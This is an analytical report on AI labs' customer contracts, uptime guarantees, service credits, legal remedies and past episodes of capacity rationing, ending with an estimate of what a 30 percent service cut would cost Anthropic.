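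Suppose a business agrees to spend at least $24 million over two years, pays $6 million in advance and uses $2 million of that in the first month. Anthropic records the $2 million as revenue and the remaining $4 million of the advance as deferred revenue. The business has promised a further $18 million, so the contract adds $22 million to the total.

That $22 million could represent very different amounts of computing. At the prices Sacra gives, $1 million buys 100 billion output tokens from Sonnet 5.5 but only 20 billion from Fable 5.1. The customer might also save most of its use for a few busy weeks, when Anthropic would need many more machines at once than if the use were spread evenly. Unless the contract also reserves throughput, the customer may have no right to use the service at that peak rate.

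The $13.8 billion in future contracted revenue also leaves out most of the work Anthropic's machines are doing. Pay-as-you-go customers can use a lot of capacity without adding to that figure, and Anthropic could halve all their rate limits without changing it. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $13.8 billion would cover less than eleven weeks of sales at that pace.

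To work out how much capacity Anthropic couldn't withdraw, an outsider would need the total processing rates it has promised, broken down by model and end date. Anthropic doesn't publish these totals.

| Customer | What the lab has promised | Notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | No known minimum amount | OpenAI doesn't guarantee notice before closing an account |
| Subscribers | An allowance that varies by plan | OpenAI doesn't guarantee notice before closing an account; a lab can also let subscriptions run out |
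| Pay-as-you-go developers | Access, with rate limits as maximums | Anthropic: 30 days to end the contract or change prices, 60 days to retire a model, none set for rate limits. OpenAI: 14 days to change prices under its 2025 agreement, normally six months to retire a model |
| Businesses with a minimum spend | The minimum alone promises no processing rate; negotiated promises aren't public | OpenAI's 2025 agreement normally lasts until the end of the term; Anthropic's negotiated periods aren't public |
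| Buyers of reserved throughput | A set processing rate, usually for one model | Commitments last up to 12 months under Anthropic's old product and up to three years under OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity; early exit rights aren't public |
| Governments | Service for a set term under OpenAI's reseller agreement; negotiated amounts aren't public | Depends on the contract; terms of the largest contracts generally aren't public |

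## What does it cost to break a service guarantee?

A provider that misses a service guarantee usually owes the customer a service credit. The provider's terms define what counts as a failure and usually exclude requests refused under a rate limit. A provider may therefore owe nothing if it lowers its rate limits, but could owe a month's fees if it turns away the same requests with server errors.

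### How providers measure uptime

A service level agreement sets a target for uptime, the share of a month in which the service works. In a 30-day month, a target of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of failure, and 99 percent allows a little over seven hours.

Providers measure uptime by counting error codes. Each request to a model returns a three-digit status code. A code of 200 means success, and codes from 500 to 599, written 5xx, mean the server failed. A code of 429 means "too many requests", which counts as the customer's error.

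The table compares three current agreements. Microsoft (2025) covers the OpenAI models it sells on Azure, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers Bedrock, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* covers Gemini.

| | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime target | 99.9 percent | 99.9 percent | 99.5 percent, or 95 percent for some models |
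| How it counts failures | Share of requests that return an error, averaged over every minute | Share of requests that return a 500 error, averaged over five-minute intervals | Minutes with more than 5 percent 5xx errors, in runs of at least five minutes |
| Credit, as a share of the month's bill | 10 percent below 99.9; 25 percent below 99 | 10 percent below 99.9; 25 percent below 99; 100 percent below 95 | 10 percent below 99.5; 25 percent below 99; 50 percent below 95 |
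| Deadline for claims | 60 days after the incident | End of the second billing cycle after the incident | 30 days after the customer qualifies |

These methods can give very different results. Suppose 4 percent of a customer's requests return a server error throughout a month. Microsoft and AWS would both record 96 percent uptime and owe a 25 percent credit. Google would record perfect uptime, because the error rate never passed 5 percent. If the error rate were 6 percent, Google would record no uptime and owe a 50 percent credit, AWS would owe a 100 percent credit, and Microsoft would still owe 25 percent.

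Microsoft and AWS count any interval without requests as error-free, so a customer whose software sensibly stops sending requests during an outage raises the recorded uptime.

Providers can also change the targets. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promised 99.5 percent uptime for every model it covered. Six weeks later, Google lowered the target to 95 percent for some models, which allows 36 hours of downtime a month instead of less than four. Microsoft promises not to change its terms during a subscription's initial period, and to give 90 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage customers.

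Customers have to claim their credits. AWS requires request logs and a list of every five-minute interval with less than full availability. A month-long cut could mean listing 8,640 intervals. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, warns that a claim against Microsoft is likely to fail unless the customer opened a support case during the outage.

### Refusals that don't count

Customers normally get no credit for requests refused under a rate limit. Google and Microsoft exclude errors that result from quotas, which are their rate limits. AWS counts only requests that return "a 500 error code". That could mean the code 500 alone or any 5xx code, but it wouldn't naturally include 429, the code for exceeding a rate limit.

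A provider can also return a 429 when the customer has stayed within its limit. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI inference API errors* lists two possible causes for the code, a customer exceeding its quota and overloaded shared servers. Neither produces the 5xx error that Google's agreement requires.

One pay-as-you-go customer described this in a forum post, *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*. About 4.6 percent of its 1,987 requests still failed after several retries, although the customer was well below its quota. The failures came in bursts on particular days. If Google had returned 5xx errors instead, some of those bursts might have counted as downtime.

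A single fault can produce both codes. Pingoru, a site that collects incident reports, reproduces Google's account of a disruption that lasted almost two hours. A faulty change to a safety filter gave customers a mixture of 429 and 503 errors, only some of which could count towards a credit.

Microsoft's wording gives customers a slightly better argument. It defines an error as a sign that an operation failed, "such as" a 5xx code, so a 429 might count if the customer was within its quota.

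Google makes an exception for customers who buy reserved throughput. If Google refuses a request within the amount they bought, it returns a 5xx error, which counts as an error under the service guarantee.

Refusals can also count against companies that resell a model. GitLab's *AI Gateway* (2025) describes a case in which Google's 429 refusals reached users of GitLab, a software development platform, as 5xx errors. These errors counted as failures against GitLab's own reliability target, even though Google's agreement wouldn't have counted the refusals. The software firm that sold the insurer its AI assistant could have the same problem if the lab lowered the firm's rate limit.

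A lab could also withdraw capacity by making answers slower. Microsoft generally doesn't count slow answers as downtime, but it gives buyers of reserved throughput a separate speed guarantee on some models. It owes them a 10 percent credit if the model meets the guaranteed speed in fewer than 99 percent of minutes. Google's speed guarantee covers three Gemini 2.5 models and pays up to 50 percent. Both companies measure speed only on requests that succeed, so refusing some requests and answering the rest quickly would meet the speed guarantee, though it could break the uptime guarantee.

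### What labs' own priority tiers guarantee

OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* contains its strongest published guarantee. Customers buy a set number of tokens per minute for at least 30 days, with a 99.9 percent uptime guarantee and a minimum speed. For GPT-5.5, 50,000 tokens per minute cost $750 a day, or $22,500 for the 30-day minimum. OpenAI doesn't publish a table of credits for this tier, so outsiders can't work out what a failure would cost the company.

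OpenAI also sells faster processing without a reservation, at a higher price per token. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* offers no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, customers with eligible enterprise agreements may receive credits if OpenAI misses its speed target. When the service is performing poorly and a customer's traffic is rising too quickly, OpenAI may move some requests to ordinary processing.

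Customers may find it hard to prove that a provider missed a speed target. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked how to measure speed under the earlier version of the service. An OpenAI employee replied that the company was building a dashboard for customers whose contracts included the guarantee.

Anthropic's discontinued Priority Tier "targets" 99.5 percent uptime, and its public description doesn't mention credits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) also gives 99.5 percent uptime as a target for reserved Claude capacity on Bedrock. A target without a remedy is weaker than a guarantee, though a customer's signed contract may add a remedy.

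Anthropic has missed that level without any announced withdrawal. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the Claude API was available about 99.05 percent of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. If Anthropic had offered Google's credit scale and the disruption had been spread evenly over three months, Anthropic would have owed a 10 percent credit each month.

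### A 30 percent cut for one customer

Suppose a customer normally pays $1 million a month for usage, and the provider refuses 30 percent of the customer's requests, spread evenly over a 30-day billing month. If every request costs the same, the bill falls to $700,000, and the provider calculates any credit from that smaller bill.

| | Credit | Lost fees | Total cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
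| Bedrock's terms, refusals count as errors | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Google's terms, refusals count as errors | $350,000 | $300,000 | $650,000 |
| Either, refusals don't count | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

If the customer had committed to pay $1 million regardless of use, the provider would lose no fees. If the refusals counted under the service guarantee, the provider would owe a credit of $1 million on Bedrock's terms or $500,000 on Google's. Otherwise, the cut would cost it nothing that month.

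The credits would also change if half of the same cut fell in one billing month and half in the next. The customer would pay $850,000 for each month. Uptime in both months would be low enough for the largest credit, so AWS would owe $1.7 million in total and Google $850,000.

Azure's credit is harder to calculate. For pay-as-you-go services, Microsoft measures errors and fees over the 30 days up to and including the first day of an incident. That period would contain 29 normal days and one day of the cut, so uptime would be 99 percent and the credit about $99,000. The customer could argue that the last day's refusals were a separate incident. The 30-day period would then include the whole cut, and the credit would rise to $175,000.

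A provider that needs to refuse requests therefore has a strong reason to do so through rate limits, but it still gives up the $300,000 in fees. At Anthropic's average of more than six dollars of revenue per dollar of serving compute, refusing those requests would free machines that cost less than $50,000 a month.

Credits are also worth much less to a customer who leaves. AWS applies them only to future Bedrock bills, though it may choose to pay them to the customer's credit card instead. After a total withdrawal, there might be no future bills to reduce. AWS also measures availability only for models on Bedrock, so it probably wouldn't owe credits for requests to a model it had removed.

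AWS, not Anthropic, owes customers service credits for failures on Bedrock. AWS may be able to recover their cost from Anthropic if Anthropic caused the failure, but that depends on a contract that isn't public.

### Claims for more than a credit

Microsoft, AWS and Google all make credits the customer's only remedy, but Google's clause is narrower. AWS's clause covers any failure to provide Bedrock, while Google's covers a failure to meet its uptime or speed target. A Google customer could therefore argue that it can still sue if Google deliberately stops supplying the service. This is an inference from the wording, and a court might reject it.

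The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement doesn't make credits the only remedy for an outage. It uses "service credits" to mean a balance that customers buy in advance or receive as a promotion. A customer who proves that OpenAI broke the agreement can claim damages, normally capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's newer terms have the same cap, according to ConductAtlas.

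A customer that had paid $1 million a month for a year could recover at most $12 million, or $1 million if it had paid for only one month. The agreement also normally excludes indirect losses and lost profits. If an insurer had to pay one of OpenAI's rivals $390,000 for work that OpenAI would have done for $300,000, it could probably claim the extra $90,000. If the insurer also lost $5 million in profits because it settled claims late, it normally couldn't recover that money.

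Anthropic's terms exclude similar losses, according to ConductAtlas. Most of its customers would also struggle to show a breach, because Anthropic can end a standard contract on 30 days' notice.

### Breaking a contract on purpose

Courts in the United States and England generally award the same damages whether a company breaks a contract deliberately or by accident. California, whose law governs OpenAI's agreements with most business customers, doesn't allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone.

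But OpenAI's cap and its exclusion of lost profits don't apply to "gross negligence or willful misconduct". If redirecting machines to research counted as wilful misconduct, the insurer could also claim its $5 million. Courts have disagreed about similar wording:

- New York's highest court, in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), interpreted an exception for "willful acts". It held that the exception didn't cover a company that broke its contract out of financial self-interest.
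- An English judge, in *De Beers v. Atos Origin* (2010), described wilful misconduct as including a breach of duty that a company knows it is committing.

Neither decision binds a Californian arbitrator. OpenAI's agreements with customers in Europe use Irish law. Irish courts often consider English decisions, so those customers may have a better chance of avoiding the cap.

California law forbids companies to limit their liability for fraud or for deliberately injuring someone or their property. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't stop them from limiting liability for a pure breach of contract. A lab could therefore probably rely on a liability cap that had no exception for wilful misconduct.

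Lying about the reason would be riskier. If a lab moved the machines to research but told customers that a technical fault was causing the refusals, the customers might be able to sue for fraud, and the cap wouldn't protect the lab from that claim.

### Would a court order the lab to keep serving?

Courts in the United States and England usually award money rather than order a company to perform a contract. They are especially reluctant to make a company keep running a business. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), Britain's House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open, although its lease required it to.

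Courts are more willing to order a supplier to keep delivering when the customer can't buy a replacement. During the oil shortage of the 1970s, an English court stopped a supplier from cutting off a petrol company in *Sky Petroleum v. VIP Petroleum* (1974). A federal court in Florida ordered Gulf Oil to keep supplying jet fuel in *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975).

Courts could treat computing capacity the same way, though this is an inference from cases about fuel. A customer who could switch to another model within a day would probably get only money. If every lab were short of machines, the customer would have a better argument for a court order to supply capacity. A customer who had reserved a set number of tokens per minute would have the strongest argument, because the court could tell the lab exactly what to supply.

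The customer might not quickly get an order to keep the service running. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI and its customers must try to settle a dispute informally for 60 days before either can start arbitration. The agreement lets them go to court for an order against misuse of the service, but has no similar exception for orders to keep it running. However, California law allows a court to make a temporary order if the arbitrator's decision might otherwise come too late to help.

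Customers also have to bring their claims individually. If 25 or more customers with the same or similar lawyers make similar claims, the arbitration company handles them in groups of up to 50.

### What force majeure covers

A force majeure clause excuses a company when events outside its control prevent it from fulfilling a contract. The examples in OpenAI's clause include government action, terrorism, earthquakes and power failures. ConductAtlas (2026) found that OpenAI's newer terms still limit the excuse to conditions beyond a party's "reasonable control".

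A lab would find it very hard to argue that this clause covers its own decision to use its machines for research. A rise in the value of research wouldn't help, since courts don't usually excuse a company from a contract just because the contract has become less profitable.

A lab would have a better excuse if a government ordered it to stop serving a model, or if a cloud company unexpectedly cut off its machines. Even then, a customer could point out that the lab still had other machines and chose to use them for research.

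### Rules for banks and consumers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to include notice periods and service levels in their contracts with technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the supplier to keep serving the firm during an adequate transition period.

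DORA works mainly by requiring financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts. It doesn't set a fixed number of days or give every bank a direct right to a lab's machines. If the insurer in the earlier example were in the EU and relied on its AI assistant for a critical function, the software firm would have to promise it a transition period. The software firm would then want the same promise from the lab. Anthropic's standard 30 days' notice might be too short, so the software firm and the lab would probably need to negotiate a separate contract.

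European regulators also supervise technology suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The regulators can investigate these suppliers and make recommendations, but DORA doesn't give them a general power to order a supplier to keep serving a customer.

Consumers have less money at stake. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in OpenAI's consumer terms that limits the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the last 12 months' payments, and notes that EU consumer law may restrict such limits. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* sets separate terms for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Elsewhere, OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of material changes to its terms, according to ConductAtlas.

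The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019) limits how a company can change a digital service during a contract. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the company must clearly inform the consumer. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can normally leave within 30 days without charge and get a refund for the remaining period. Someone who paid €240 for a year and left after three months would get back about €180.

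It is unclear whether wanting more machines for research would be a valid reason. The directive's introduction gives growth in the number of users and "other important operational reasons" as examples. A lab could argue that research is an operational reason, but consumers could reply that the examples concern running the service they paid for.

The directive can also cover free users if the company uses their personal data for more than providing the service, such as training models. They would have the right to leave, but no subscription fee to recover.

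## What have labs done when capacity ran short?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reduced customers' access to their models when they ran short of machines, sometimes overnight. Most of those affected were free users or subscribers paying a fixed monthly price. Developers and businesses that pay by usage have generally kept their service for longer. Anthropic has also bought expensive extra capacity.

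### OpenAI's image limits

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, and people rushed to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The next day OpenAI removed the feature for free users, and a day later it limited paying users' use of it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s ‘GPUs are melting’ over Ghibli trend, places limits for paid users*.

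Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and that limits on ChatGPT's image generation would be temporary while the company made the feature more efficient. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* that Altman promised free users would soon get three images a day but didn't say how many paying users could make.

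Free users had the feature by 1 April. Around the same time, Altman warned that new releases would be late and that the service would sometimes be slow or break. People wanted more images than the machines could make, so the limits didn't free any machines for other uses. No refunds or lawsuits over the limits are known.

### Anthropic's limits on subscribers

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max plans, to start a month later. Subscribers already had an allowance that reset every five hours. The new limits added a weekly cap on use and a separate weekly cap on one model, Opus 4. Anthropic expected them to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

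The company blamed people who shared accounts, resold their access, or ran its programming agent, Claude Code, around the clock. One person on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage", according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2025).

VentureBeat reported that most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 a week. A week has 168 hours, so they could reach that cap only by running more than one copy of Claude at once. The cap on Opus 4 was 24 to 40 hours, which a developer could reach in an ordinary working week. Anyone who ran out could continue at API prices. Many users complained that Anthropic was punishing everyone for the behaviour of a few, but the weekly limits stayed.

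In March 2026 Anthropic first tried to move demand to quieter times. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) offered double the five-hour allowance from 13 to 28 March outside the busiest weekday hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. Before the promotion ended, Anthropic also began making allowances run out faster during those hours.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic explained the peak-hour change only after days of complaints, when an employee posted a thread on X. The change applied to free, Pro and Max users but did not affect their weekly limits, so people who could work outside peak hours could still use as much as before. About 7 percent of users would hit limits they would not have hit otherwise. Pro subscribers were the most likely to notice the change, while only about 2 percent of subscribers to the $200 Max plan would notice it.

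These restrictions lasted about six weeks for paying users of Claude Code. On 6 May Anthropic removed them, doubled the five-hour limits on paid plans and raised API limits for its Opus models. It had just agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* promised access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Rationing had given Anthropic some relief immediately, but it had to wait weeks for all the machines, even in an unusually fast deal.

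Anthropic's main services were down about 1 percent of the time even with rationing, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

#### Outside agent tools

Late on Friday 3 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. The change took effect that weekend. Users could still run Claude in these tools but had to pay for what they used, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

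OpenClaw can browse the web, answer messages and write code for hours without supervision. The Next Web (2026) estimated that one copy running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at API prices. A subscriber on the $200-a-month plan pays less than $7 a day. API prices include a profit, so Anthropic's costs were lower. Even if API prices were six times the cost of the compute, $1,000 of usage would cost Anthropic about $170, or 25 times what the subscriber paid.

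Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for this kind of use. The company wanted to keep the capacity for people who used its own products. According to Noqta, it offered subscribers a credit worth one month's subscription, up to 30 percent off usage bought in advance, and refunds. The makers of the outside tools had almost no time to prepare for their users' higher bills.

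#### A smaller bonus

By August Anthropic was temporarily giving subscribers 50 percent more weekly use of Claude Code. It then announced that a permanent 25 percent increase over the standard limit would replace this from 14 September. A subscriber with a standard limit of 100 hours a week would go from 150 hours to 125, a cut of 17 percent.

Anthropic's announcement described the cut as a permanent increase before it gave the 17 percent figure. Reece (2026), a software developer who quoted the announcement on 29 August, had to read it a few times before he realised it was bad news. The cut applied to Pro, Max, Team and per-user Enterprise plans, so it affected some businesses. They had about two weeks' notice. They still had more than the old standard limit, which may have made the cut easier to accept. A lab that expects to need machines back could prepare by calling any extra allowance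 temporary.

#### What the limits cost Anthropic

The complaints didn't visibly hurt sales. According to Rijo's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, immediately after the peak-hour limits and the change to agent tools. Growth that fast could hide the loss of many unhappy subscribers, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the limits.

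Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* said the limits had frustrated many of Anthropic's customers. It advised companies to resist long contracts and consider using several labs' models. A company that follows this advice can leave more easily if Anthropic cuts its service, but it may have a weaker claim to that service.

### The lawsuit over Claude Max

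Karl Kahn, who subscribed to Claude Max, sued Anthropic in June 2026. He asked for refunds and for permission to represent other subscribers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage*. A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined the case.

Anthropic had advertised its $100 and $200 Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. Those multiples applied to each five-hour session but not to the weekly limits. Kahn and Smith calculated that for one model, Sonnet 4, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly use and the $200 plan gave six times.

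Their figure of six fits Anthropic's own estimates from 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) gave a weekly range of 40 to 80 hours of Sonnet 4, apparently for Pro, and a range exactly six times as high for the $200 plan. Kahn said that one session of maximum use could consume 15 percent of his weekly allowance. About seven such sessions would use up the allowance, although a week has room for 33.

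Anthropic argued that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. It also pointed to a help page saying that the multiples applied per session. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse wasn't persuaded, and wrote that people who pay monthly could plausibly expect five or 20 times as much use per month (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, 6 November).

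Tse allowed the claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation to proceed, along with Smith's claim under a state consumer law. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Anthropic could still win.

A lab planning a withdrawal would probably be more interested in Kahn and Smith's claim that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods, after subscribers had paid for the month. Tse dismissed that claim but gave the plaintiffs leave to amend it, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026).

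The claims that survived mainly concern the ratio between plans, which would stay the same if Anthropic halved every plan's allowance. Anthropic could also make "20x" true for a whole week by lowering Pro's weekly limit, which would free some machines. Pro subscribers might then complain, but they would need to show that Anthropic had broken a different promise.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March 2026, six months after launching the Sora app, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. The company told CNN that it needed to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the computing power for its coding and business products.

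Sora was an easy product to give up. It was losing roughly $1 million a day, and its daily users had fallen from a peak of about a million to less than half that, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

The Sora app and website closed on 26 April, 33 days after the announcement. Developers could use the API until 24 September, which gave them six months to find a replacement. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* explains how to export videos and covers refunds and credits.

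Disney had much less warning. It had agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. According to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, staff from both companies reportedly met about a joint project half an hour before the Disney team learned that Sora was closing. A source told Axios that the deal ended before any money changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Disney responded politely in public and said it would keep working with AI companies.

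OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a model code-named Spud before announcing Sora's closure. Spud was for coding and business products, but OpenAI had only just completed its initial development, so customers probably weren't using it yet. Some of the machines may therefore have helped to finish or test Spud. This makes Sora the closest known case of a lab taking machines from customers for its own development work, although OpenAI intended to sell the result.

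Closing Sora was a small withdrawal of capacity. A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, about 2 percent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Sora's computing bill could have been larger than its loss, since some users paid, but closing it clearly freed far less than half of OpenAI's serving capacity.

The closure may not be permanent. In October The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was planning to bring it back.

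### Which customers lose service first

| Change | Announced | Took effect | Who lost service | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT image limits | 27 March 2025 for paying users | At once; free users lost access a day earlier | Free users, then paying users | Free users had access by 1 April |
| Claude weekly limits | 28 July 2025 | 28 August 2025 | Under 5 percent of subscribers, by Anthropic's estimate | Limits stayed; users could buy more |
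| Claude peak-hour limits | By 27 March 2026 | Before Anthropic explained them | Free, Pro and Max users | Anthropic removed them for paying Claude Code users on 6 May |
| Sora closure | 24 March 2026 | App on 26 April, API on 24 September | Consumers, then developers | OpenAI reportedly planned to revive it |
| End of subscription cover for outside agents | 3 April 2026 | That weekend | Subscribers using tools such as OpenClaw | Credits, discounts and refunds |
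| Smaller Claude Code bonus | By 29 August 2026 | 14 September 2026 | Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise users | Limits remained above the old standard |

Free users usually lose service before paying users, and consumers before developers. OpenAI removed image generation for free users a day before it limited subscribers, and closed the Sora app five months before the API. Anthropic's peak-hour limits didn't apply to Team or Enterprise plans.

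But paying more doesn't always protect a customer. The weekly limits and the ban on outside agents affected some people on Anthropic's most expensive plans because they used far more computing than they paid for. Someone who pays $20 a month and asks Claude three questions a day may be more profitable than someone who pays $200 and runs ten agents all night. The labs seem to cut service first where they lose the least revenue per machine freed.

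This also explains why Anthropic so often lets people continue at API prices. Users decide whether their work is worth paying for, so Anthropic doesn't need to decide whose work matters most. Many will stop, which frees machines, and the rest will bring in more money.

Developers who pay by usage have fared better so far, even though most have no right to a particular amount of service. None of these changes is known to have reduced anyone's reserved throughput, but a large business that lost capacity under a private contract might settle privately, so some cuts may have gone unreported.

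### Buying more capacity instead

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. The company said in its prospectus that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

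Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even after paying for the expensive compute, so the extra capacity did less damage than the loss suggests.

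The change in computing costs is a better guide. These costs rose by ten cents per dollar of revenue, or about $1.7 billion for the quarter. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which presumably excludes the donation charges, fell by only four percentage points, from 19 to 15 percent, or about $0.7 billion. Other costs must therefore have grown more slowly than revenue, offsetting some of the increase.

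Revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the same quarter. If Anthropic needed the short-term machines to serve even a third of that growth, it probably did better to buy them than to turn customers away. But it is hard to know how much of the growth depended on them, because Anthropic moves work freely between its machines and could have used some of the new capacity for research.

Anthropic both bought and rationed capacity: it spent the $5.0 billion and reduced the Claude Code bonus in the same quarter. It seems to have been willing to pay high prices for more capacity overall, while giving less of it to subscribers whose extra use brought in no extra money.

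OpenAI also looked for more computing capacity while closing Sora. On the day it announced the closure, it told employees that other executives would take over safety and security from Altman so that he could concentrate on raising money and securing data centres and other computing resources.

Both companies seem to prefer buying capacity to dropping customers who pay well. They could buy it because machines were for sale and investors were willing to fund the purchases.

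### Shortages caused by demand and by research

The labs generally said they imposed these restrictions because of demand or the cost of heavy users. When Anthropic limits one subscriber because demand is high, the machine that would have served them usually serves another customer, and the company may earn more from it than before. But a machine moved to research brings in no sales, at least until the research produces something to sell.

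Many customers will put up with limits on a popular product if they expect the company to add machines soon. They might be less patient if they knew the company had enough machines and had given them to its own researchers. No known episode tests this, since even Sora's users heard mainly that OpenAI had other products to focus on.

But the difference between the two kinds of shortage isn't always clear. In the first half of 2026, when Anthropic introduced the peak-hour limits, serving customers took only about 27 percent of its compute. Moving one in every 15 of its research machines to serving customers would have increased its serving capacity by nearly a fifth. That might have been enough to avoid the limits, since they affected only 7 percent of users.

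Anthropic may have had good reasons not to move more research machines to serving Claude. Some may have been unsuitable for the work, and a large training run can't easily give up its chips for six hours every weekday. Anthropic may also have already moved as many machines as it could. But if it could have moved more and chose not to, its subscribers were short of capacity partly because it kept those machines for research.

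## Could a lab afford to lose the revenue, and who could object?

A lab could run out of money by withdrawing capacity even if it broke no contracts, because it would still owe its cloud bills but lose sales that helped pay them. Anthropic told investors that it has to expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, about $70 billion of which fall due in the year after September 2026.

### What a 30 percent cut would cost

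In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure. If it cut its service by 30 percent and lost the same share of its revenue, it would lose about $5.1 billion a quarter, or $20.3 billion a year.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit, according to Sean. The total of $146.7 billion would replace the lost revenue for a little over seven years if nothing else changed.

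Anthropic now has far more than that. Anthropic (2026) announced that its share offering brought in about $91.6 billion in November and that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. The two sales raise the total to about $264 billion before fees, equal to 13 years of lost revenue.

Anthropic's finances were also fairly healthy before any cut. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. After a 30 percent cut, compute would cost Anthropic 83 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 58. The company has survived a much higher ratio, spending about two dollars on compute per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, according to Zinner.

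A 30 percent cut in service could reduce Anthropic's revenue by less than 30 percent if the company began with free users and subscribers who use far more than they pay for. The loss could also exceed 30 percent if customers who lost part of their service took the rest of their business elsewhere.

### Bills that keep growing

The main problem with the seven-year figure is that it assumes Anthropic's costs stay constant. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that, according to the November filing, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. If that includes the $70.7 billion due in the first year, as it seems to, the remaining $380.9 billion falls in the 39 months from October 2027. That averages $117 billion a year, about three times what Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter.

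The table shows what would happen if revenue stopped growing, with and without a 30 percent cut. It treats the commitments as Anthropic's whole compute bill and keeps other costs, excluding the donation charges, at their third-quarter pace of about $22.6 billion a year.

| Billions of dollars a year | No cut | 30 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 67.8 | 47.5 |
| Shortfall in the year to September 2027 | 25.5 | 45.8 |
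| Average yearly shortfall from October 2027 to the end of 2030 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| When $264 billion would run out | Early 2031 | Early 2030 |

With flat revenue, Anthropic would run out of money in a little over four years even if it kept every customer. The cut would make that happen about a year sooner. Anthropic's commitments only make sense for a company that expects to grow a lot, so a withdrawal would be most dangerous if it stopped that growth.

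These dates are rough. Anthropic could escape some conditional commitments, pay part of its chip rent with Broadcom's notes, or leave the SpaceXAI agreements. Some of its other costs, such as shares given to employees, don't use cash. But its other costs would probably rise over four years.

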